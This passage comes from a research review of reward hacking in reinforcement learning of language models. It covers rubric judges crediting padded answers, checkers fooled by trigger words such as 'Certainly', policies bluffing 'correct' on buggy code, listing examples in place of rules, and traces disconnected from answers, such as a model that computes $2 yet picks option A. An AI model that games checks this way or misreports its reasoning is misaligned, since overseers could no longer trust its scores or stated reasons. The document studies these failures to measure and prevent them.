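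### What a panel rejects

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, re-scored answers with three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to make shared errors less likely. Their training judges marked each answer against a list of weighted criteria written for the question, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the judge credited. The lists came from RubricHub, a collection of criteria derived from reference answers.

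They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Before training, they compared both judges with the panel's majority vote.

| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly credit a criterion, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
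| Verdicts that wrongly credit a criterion, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The last two rows are shares of all verdicts. The false positive rates must be higher, because they are shares of only the verdicts on criteria that the answer fails to meet.

To follow exploitation during training, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at what the policy has just gained. Let $N$ be 1 for a criterion that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w$ for the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

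$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

summed over all criteria of 300 test questions. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Larger policies showed the same pattern. On medical questions with the weak judge, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% and gained about 25 points. Policy size had also made little difference to overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

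The trend in this rate is more informative than its level. A judge that errs at random will credit some unmet criteria at one checkpoint that it didn't credit at the one before, so the rate would be above zero even if the policy had learned nothing. The rate can also rise because real gains run out, which leaves errors as a larger share of the newly credited criteria. This can't fully explain the weak medical run, because the panel's score for that policy fell slightly, from 0.379 at step 250 to 0.360 at step 450.

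Results on a separate benchmark support the same conclusion. HealthBench grades medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, with GPT-4.1 as the judge in this test. The initial model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance in training could account for part of a difference this small.

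They then used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. A judge would make this error by accepting "metal fatigue in a suspension cable" for a criterion that asks for both metal fatigue and an eyebar. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. If judges of such different quality fail in the same ways, the panel may well share some of these weaknesses.

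The comparison with human experts also gives reason for caution. Medical and science specialists had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as "met" or "not met". Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well each model matched their labels using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Model | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
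| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the strong training judge's new credits. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, because the training judge matched the experts as well as the panel members did. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they count only unanimous rejections, but that holds only if the three models rarely all reject a criterion that an answer meets. The experts had also marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against a judge of this kind. The panel's accuracy on a policy's exploits is therefore untested, and the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' study failed completely on such exploits.

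### More criteria met, worse answers

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a decline in quality if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the initial model on 500 questions. When given the criteria, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of the questions. Without the criteria, the same panel preferred the initial model's answer on 78.4%.

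| | Initial model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The criteria suggest a reason, since about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The incentive resembles the simple keyword count in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, which also led a policy to pad its answers. Scoring based on a reference answer tends to take this form because it is much easier to list what an expert included than everything the expert took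 care not to write.

The ratings without criteria are also slanted. The prompt told the models to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and its scale for factual correctness counts false claims instead of measuring their share. When a policy's answers met more of the content criteria, they contained more false claims, but only because they contained more claims overall, and the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A reader who wants a thorough answer might penalize the extra false claims less than the panel did.

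On HealthBench questions, where about 76% of the weight rewards content, the disagreement was milder. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and in pairs with a clear winner, a majority vote without the criteria preferred the initial model 57% of the time. Yet this is the benchmark where the strong-judge run seemed to keep improving. Its rising score shows that the policy met more of the physicians' criteria, but not necessarily that its answers got better.

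### Length, format and tone

Answers grew in every one of Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, and grew more with the weak judge.

| Questions | Growth with weak judge | Growth with strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

In the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. If the weak-judge run started from the same length, its answers ended at about 8,500 characters, close to the 2,000-token limit, which may be the only reason they stopped growing.

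Answers to the medical questions became more cautious in tone after training. They met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, the largest gain of any category. A policy can meet many of these criteria with one stock sentence that advises the reader to see a doctor. The share of style and formatting criteria met rose much less, from 54.2% to 59.9%, perhaps because the initial model already met most of them. Despite the added disclaimers, the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

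*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar growth in answer length. On PRBench, a benchmark of professional questions, average answers grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900 in both, whichever judge provided the reward. The runs had no effective KL penalty to limit how far the policies drifted. Growth under every judge suggests that something the runs shared, such as the form of the reward or the limit on length, was at least partly the cause. The paper leaves open whether the extra text was useful elaboration or exploitation.

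Penalising length may not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' curve also fitted these results, and adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A length correction probably wouldn't prevent the refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b either, because they relied on invented rules and not just on length.

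## Training runs in which the true score of every answer is known

A stronger judge can't reveal an error that it shares with the training judge. Some researchers therefore train on tasks where a program can compute the true score of every answer. They deliberately corrupt the reward, train the policy on it, and record both the corrupted and true scores at each step, so they can measure the proxy gap directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that outside such tasks, even a complete record of training may not determine which accepted answers are correct.

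### Random errors and triggers

Egashira and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models answered about 20% correctly at first and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. The researchers then introduced different faults into the checker.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| random errors | slower learning, similar final level |
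| rejects correct answers in a common format | slower learning, similar final level |
| rejects correct answers in English | longer delay |
| accepts wrong answers close to the right one | plateau |
| accepts anything containing "Certainly" | plateau |
| accepts anything containing "python" | collapse |

When the checker wrongly rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to get past the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

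Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with the keyword "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly correct working, but with "python" it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they averaged the advantages that outputs containing it would have received under the accurate checker. Phrases that were common at first led to collapse if this average was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Phrases that were rare at first disappeared if the average was negative, but could still spread alongside correct answers if it was positive.

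The checker's initial false positive rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but training ended worse. In runs that would otherwise have plateaued, using the accurate checker every tenth step meant that progress was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

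Random errors do less harm, within limits. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, but reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

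Some of this tolerance may be specific to Qwen models, which appear in 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A model that improves this much from rewards that carry no information about correctness can make a noisy checker look better than it is.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests ways to correct training updates for the checker's known error rates. One method needs only the false rejection rate, which it estimates by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers' errors. Egashira and colleagues describe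 the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. This makes sense for random errors, which mainly weaken the signal, but larger updates would also reinforce a trigger faster. No study in Gupta and Joshi's survey had tested such corrections against errors that a policy can exploit.

### Seven ways to spoil one reward

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, scored explanations as well as outcomes. In their task, access rules written as code allow or block a software agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features' values.

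The policy explains a decision in a few sentences, and a program identifies the features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true score is the F1 score of the two, minus penalties for excess length and for naming the wrong decision. It applies only to the visible explanation, not to any hidden reasoning trace.

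A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.731 before this training. After 150 steps with the exact score as the reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The researchers then trained it with seven spoiled verifiers. They had measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half.

| Verifier | What it does | Selection error | Final true score |
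|---|---|---|---|
| sufficiency | asks only whether the cited features fix the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| recall only | rewards coverage of a reason and ignores extra features | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| outcome only | checks only the decision, allow or block | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| 15% noise | misreads each feature at random | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| coarse categories | confuses similar features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
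| outdated rules | lacks one access rule | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| language model | has Claude Haiku identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy exploited the first two verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, but only three mattered. The sufficiency verifier gave it 1.00, while its true score was 0.55. The padded explanations had fewer words than those at the start of training, so monitoring length would not have revealed the padding.

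The recall-only verifier is the closest to a reward derived from a reference answer. It treats the correct reason as a list of key points and gives credit for each one an answer covers. The plain keyword count in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* works in much the same way and also led to padding. However, the recall-only verifier accepts any of several correct reasons, whereas an expert usually supplies one answer.

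Learning stalled with the outcome-only verifier because almost every explanation named the right decision, so 137 of 150 steps had identical rewards and produced no update. Noise weakened the learning signal. Misreading 15% of features corrupts about 80% of the scores, and the policy trained at that noise level ended below its starting point. At 5% noise, the policy still improved to 0.821. In an earlier set-up that did not limit the size of updates, the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

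The remaining verifiers did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly. The one with outdated rules gave scores more than 0.3 too low by the end, but an error shared by a whole group cancels out. The result for the language model, Haiku, is less reassuring than it looks because Haiku only had to identify the features that a text cited, and a program did the rest. Deciding whether an answer is as good as an expert's is much harder.

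### Is overrating worse than underrating?

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final score of the exact-reward runs, 0.871, minus the score of the spoiled run. They fit it with

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ the share of steps that produced an update. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them, a ratio of 2.3.

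The slopes differ largely because of $u$, not because overrating did 2.3 times as much damage. The noise runs made an update at every step, while the sufficiency runs skipped between a third and a half of theirs. The sufficiency verifier and 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar damage (0.204 and 0.232 for the verifier, 0.193 and 0.223 for the noise).

Fitting the same published figures to selection error alone gives a slope of 0.60 for overrating and 0.76 for underrating, which reverses their order. The outcome-only run causes the reversal, because its selection error was close to chance but it hardly trained. Without that run, the slope for overrating is about 1.0. Weighting by updates is reasonable, because a model can't learn a bad habit from a skipped step, but the figure of 2.3 depends heavily on that choice. The damage measure also counts missed gains, so a model that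 never trained would show damage of 0.140.

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, a second model family and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, below the original runs' average of 0.218, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the gap. The recall-only verifier did more damage than the sufficiency verifier under the same settings (0.122 against 0.083). The ratio of slopes was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction is better supported than the size.

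The model's initial ability also mattered. Raising the second model's score from 0.672 to 0.764 before reinforcement learning increased the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, so a flawed verifier can appear safe when the policy trained against it is weak.

### When a policy learns to bluff

A policy can also earn reward for a claim that the checker doesn't test. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model that answers "buggy" must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns $r$ if a program confirms the failure. Tests can't prove a function correct, so a model that answers "correct" earns a fixed reward $b$ without any check.

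On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An attempt at a counterexample succeeds with probability $p$, so it earns $pr$ on average. If $k$ of the $n$ outputs in a group are bluffs, subtracting the group's mean gives each bluff an expected advantage of

$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

Training should therefore favour honest attempts when $pr/b$ is above 1. One of the code models had a $p$ of 0.735. If both verdicts gave a reward of 1 and half the group bluffed, each bluff would have an expected advantage of 0.13 and each attempt would have one of −0.13, even though most attempts succeed.

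Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics. No run above it ended in collapse, which they define as giving honest answers in at most 20% of cases where a bluff was possible. But some runs below it recovered, because practice at finding valid evidence raised $p$. They compared these runs with a "lottery" that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the initial success rate. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the checked runs stayed honest or became honest again, while every lottery run collapsed. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, so the difference came from what the policy could learn.

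Raising the reward for counterexamples has limits. Training on correct functions, for which "correct" is the right answer, also makes models more likely to bluff by giving that answer for buggy ones, so honesty can fall before it rises. When the ratio is far above the threshold, training on buggy functions instead makes models less likely to recognise correct ones. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions, down from 80% and 74% before training. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs that started with a high reward and then lowered it ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for runs that used the lower reward throughout.

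On the easier puzzles, a linear classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training still separated true claims from false ones in all ten collapsed models, so these models had not simply lost the ability to tell the two apart. "Bluffing" is a fair description of that result, although the researchers report this test only for the logic puzzles.

The mathematics test used ordinary reference answers. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $\lambda$ is below $p/(1-p)$, which is about 2.3 for a model that is right 70% of the time. With a high enough penalty, the policy learned to say "I don't know" on problems it could often solve. A judge that reliably accepts vague answers would create a similar incentive to hedge. The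 exact thresholds may not carry over to standard GRPO, because these runs did not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### A list in place of a rule

The error can also be an ordinary oversight in the checker's design. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the model gets descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passes too. A stricter checker renames the trains first, which leaves a real rule valid but makes the list fail.

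Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, changing only the checker. When they trained with the lenient checker, the lenient and strict scores rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The exploit would not have been visible in a run that ended at step 200. When they trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

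Helff and colleagues also tested finished models and found lists in place of rules only among models trained with checkable rewards. GPT-5 nano gave such answers to 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs for two reasons. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models trained with checkable rewards never used the shortcut. A version of the larger Olmo model with longer reinforcement learning used it 13 times in 1,000 tasks.

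### Errors that nobody designed

A mistake in an expert's answer usually affects one prompt, but a judge's bias toward confident openings or long lists affects nearly all of them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this difference with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems, for which they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

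Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of what the checker accepted. After training, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted error and 16% when all 64 problems shared the same one. The problems share parameters, so when the checker rejects an answer on one problem, training makes that answer less likely on the others too. Giving each problem separate parameters removed this effect. The 16% is uncertain because one collapsed run raised the average, but at triple the learning rate all ten runs amplified the shared error. If this holds for larger models, scattered errors in reference answers are less dangerous than a consistent preference in the judge.

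The evidence on natural errors is mixed. The incomplete code tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that about half of the programs the tests seemed to accept wrongly were correct on inspection, which may partly explain the result. Wrong reference answers did more harm in another study they cite, which used a model's own mistakes as references. The loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were, and correcting for the known error rates didn't help. An expert's mistakes may differ from a model's, so these figures don't predict how much harm errors in expert data would do.

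Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when the feature a bias favoured was less related to the task.

The policies in the exact-score experiments above had at most 7 billion parameters, and their answers were sums, verdicts or short explanations that a program could score. Legal opinions can't be scored this way, but the selection-error test may still be usable for them, since it needs only pairs of answers in which the better one is known. A developer could make such pairs by deleting a key fact from an expert answer or adding irrelevant facts to it, although this would test only for the faults the developer thought to plant.

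## Interventions and audits that test whether the reasoning produces the answer

Knowing the true score of every answer doesn't tell a researcher whether the policy used its reasoning trace to produce those answers. When only the answer is scored, the policy may skip the trace, as in the proof runs where traces shrank to a few tokens. A token count usually reveals this. The trace may also lead to one answer while the policy gives another, which a careful reader can spot. Or the policy may write a full trace that has no influence on its answer. Reading the trace can't reveal this lack of influence, because a policy that settles on an answer before it starts reasoning may still write a trace that fits. To detect it, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

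### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

The simplest intervention cuts the reasoning trace short and makes the model answer immediately. Others insert a mistake into the trace or replace all of it with different text. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the trace probably had little influence on it.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses short Python programs to make the corruption test more exact. The researchers take a correct trace of a program's run, change the value of one variable, and check whether the model gives the result that follows from the new value. Each altered trace has only one correct continuation, so they can tell whether an answer changed because the model followed the trace or because the altered text confused it. They also run the reverse test, giving a corrected trace to a model that had answered wrongly.

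*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that text inserted into the traces of finished reasoning models can influence their outputs. The researchers inserted hints into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, with 100 samples for each of 50 queries, and counted how often the output still contained an expected element.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a single cut to the trace can make an important step look irrelevant. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines sudden jumps in the probability of the final answer during a trace. Cutting the trace just before a jump could leave the answer unchanged, apparently because the model could work out the rest from the remaining text. Cutting just after a jump removed only text that the model no longer needed.

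### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut each trace at every token. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives its own final answer after the first $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

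where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, a cut that lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 contributes 0.37 to the average, and one that lowers it to 0.85 contributes 0.003. A CIR near zero means that the policy would have given much the same answer without the trace.

For their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), they delete the stated answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A trace can leave out steps and still score 1. The formula also compares GPT-4o-mini's two answers only with each other, so a trace that leads clearly to one answer can score 1 even if the policy gave a different one.

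Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises whose answers a program can score. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. In a similar run with a Llama model, the traces for one number puzzle had become, by the end, the placeholder "reasoning process here", copied from the format description in the prompt.

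This is probably because the model could learn many of these tasks without written reasoning. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly. Compared with the model trained to write out its reasoning, this version was about 5 points more accurate on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, and 18 points less accurate on the other tasks.

The 50-point mark is therefore specific to this set of tasks. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Written steps probably help more on these problems than in rotating a small matrix.

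Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. One published trace from the trained MATH policy finds the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trace treats it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. An outside reader could still easily get 4.5 from this trace, and the policy may have relied on it.

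### Expert traces and a joint reward

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from o3-mini, a stronger model, but not on the final answers. The table shows approximate values after reinforcement learning.

| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
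| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. The traces must therefore have taught the model something about solving the tasks, not just a more detailed style. This method also uses demonstrations without turning them into a reward, although it requires the expert's reasoning as well as the answer.

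A joint reward works without expert traces. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the score for the final answer:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR}$$

With both weights at 1, rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. CIR was measured at only ten points in each trace to save computation.

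A policy could raise SR by restating the question in its trace, because the outside reader would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting restatements as well as answers, and SR still rose. The joint reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the initial model almost always failed. In one published trace from the CIR run, the task is to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The trace fills two lists with numbers such as 992 and 210, then gives 557 as the number of swaps needed. This reasoning does not solve the problem, even though the answer may well depend on it.

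Truncation rewards may encourage bad traces. *CRoS* (2026) points out that leaving useful information out of a trace makes the policy's answer closer to a guess, which is likely to change wherever the trace is cut. Policies trained with two truncation rewards, one of them CIR, explicitly derived the answer in only 27% and 30% of their traces, compared with 74% for the paper's own reward, which uses scrambled traces. Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes taught policies to correct themselves less, because a policy that notices and corrects a mistake keeps its answer and loses the reward.

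These findings are hard to reconcile with the rise in SR under the CIR reward, since an outside reader can't recover an answer from a trace that lacks the information. The comparison also comes from researchers with a competing method. Rewarding CIR and SR together might prevent the policy from removing information from its traces, but Yu and colleagues added only one of these rewards at a time.

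### When the target is a human rating

In these experiments, a program could check whether an answer was correct. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied a reward closer to one built from expert answers. Their models look at an image, write a reasoning trace, and give the image a quality score. One version of the reward depends on how close the score is to the image's average human rating, and another on whether the model ranks pairs of images as people did.

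The experiment replaced each trace with one that the same model had written about another image, or with filler tokens of the same length. The table shows how well the scores then correlated with human ratings of the actual image, for models trained to give scores close to human ratings.

| Model | Own trace | Another image's trace | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, initial | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
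| 7B, trained | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 32B, initial | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, trained | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The initial models followed a misleading trace almost completely, and the trained models followed it much less, especially the smaller one. But replacing the trace with filler hardly affected any of them. A model can evidently score the image without a meaningful trace and still follow a misleading one. Swapping in a misleading trace therefore tests whether the trace influences the answer, while replacing it with filler tests whether the model can answer without it. A researcher who ran only one test could draw the wrong conclusion about the initial models.

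The trained models' traces were still informative. When the initial 7B model used traces from its trained version, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. When the trained model used the initial model's traces, its correlation barely fell, from 0.89 to 0.88. Reinforcement learning had improved the traces while making the 7B model less dependent on them.

Li and colleagues also trained a model with a cue in the prompt that matched the human ratings on about 90% of training images. One cue was a neutral sentence that appeared eight times in the prompt for good images and once for bad ones. On test images with the same pattern, this model reached a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for a model trained with the cue assigned at random. When the pattern was reversed, the model trained on the matching cue fell to 0.59, while the other stayed at 0.83. A reward for agreeing with people can teach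 a policy to use a feature that happens to accompany their judgments.

### A correct calculation beside a wrong choice

A similar coincidence can train a model to give an answer that doesn't match its own correct reasoning trace. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with the correct answer always placed at option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn the rewards either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 questions with the options in random order.

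The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99% of the time, and its accuracy was 26%, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. It could often still do the arithmetic. In one example, the 3-billion-parameter model had to work out how much more one juice box cost than another. In its trace, it correctly subtracted \$9 from \$11 and got \$2, which was option D, but it chose A, which was 3.

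Mishra and colleagues counted such mismatches in two ways. A program compared the last number in the trace with the correct answer, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. They then retrained the biased models for 200 steps on shuffled options. The table gives mismatches as a share of all test questions, averaged over training runs.

| Model | Method | Shuffled training | Always A | After retraining |
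|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | number | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | judge | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | number | 0% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | judge | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | number | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | judge | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The two methods disagree widely on the 3-billion-parameter model. The program misses correct traces whose last number isn't the answer. The judge may credit too many traces, since it found mismatches in 11.4% of cases even for a small model trained normally. Larger Qwen models were less prone to the shortcut, and the program measured rates of 4.4% at 7 billion parameters and 1.7% at 14 billion.

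Retraining removed the mismatches from the 3-billion-parameter model but not from the smaller one, whose runs varied a lot. The habit of choosing A also lasted longer on other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, two of the small model's runs still chose A about 84% of the time after retraining. When asked to choose between a violent career and an honest one, the small model picked the violent one in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. After retraining, the model still picked the violent career in 70% of samples when that was option A. These tests are small, and the last used a single prompt, but they show that better accuracy on the training task doesn't prove that a shortcut is gone.

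The order of training may have increased the mismatch. The models first learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. In the first two stages, they could learn to choose A without generating any reasoning beforehand. Training with the reasoning first throughout might have produced fewer mismatches.

Reasoning and answers can also disagree without a planted shortcut. *CLARity* (2025) identifies three kinds of mismatch in responses to multiple-choice law questions after ordinary training for exact matches. Some traces rejected every option, some accepted more options than the answer included, and some settled on one option before the answer gave an unrelated one. Adding a reward for consistency reduced all three.

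Supervised training on reasoning can also help. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models trained on a teacher's explanations gave answers that matched their own explanations 7 percentage points more often than models trained with GRPO on the answer alone. The teacher had written each explanation to fit the correct label, so the training data contained explanations and answers that agreed.

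In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025), the policy answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again given its own reasoning trace and the options in a different order. It earns a bonus if it reaches the same correct answer both times. A policy that always chose A would usually miss the bonus, because A would now stand for a different option.

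### Correct answers by search and guesswork

A trace can influence the answer and agree with it, yet rely on a method that doesn't establish the result. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They looked for correct answers that came from numerical search, incomplete enumeration, guessing or recall instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The share of correct answers that came from such shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, and was about 21% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

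The share of solutions the auditor flagged rose with difficulty. For the strongest version in each model family, it was 2.2% on easy problems, 16.1% on competition-level problems and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. These shares include solutions with wrong answers.

In one flagged chemistry solution, the model recalled a thallium salt and checked that its metal content matched the given 81%, but it didn't calculate the figure for other salts, so the check can't rule them out. Ren and colleagues' classification of a mathematics solution as a shortcut is more debatable. The model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, so it took the sixth root, tested numbers near it, and multiplied candidates until one set matched. A number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer.

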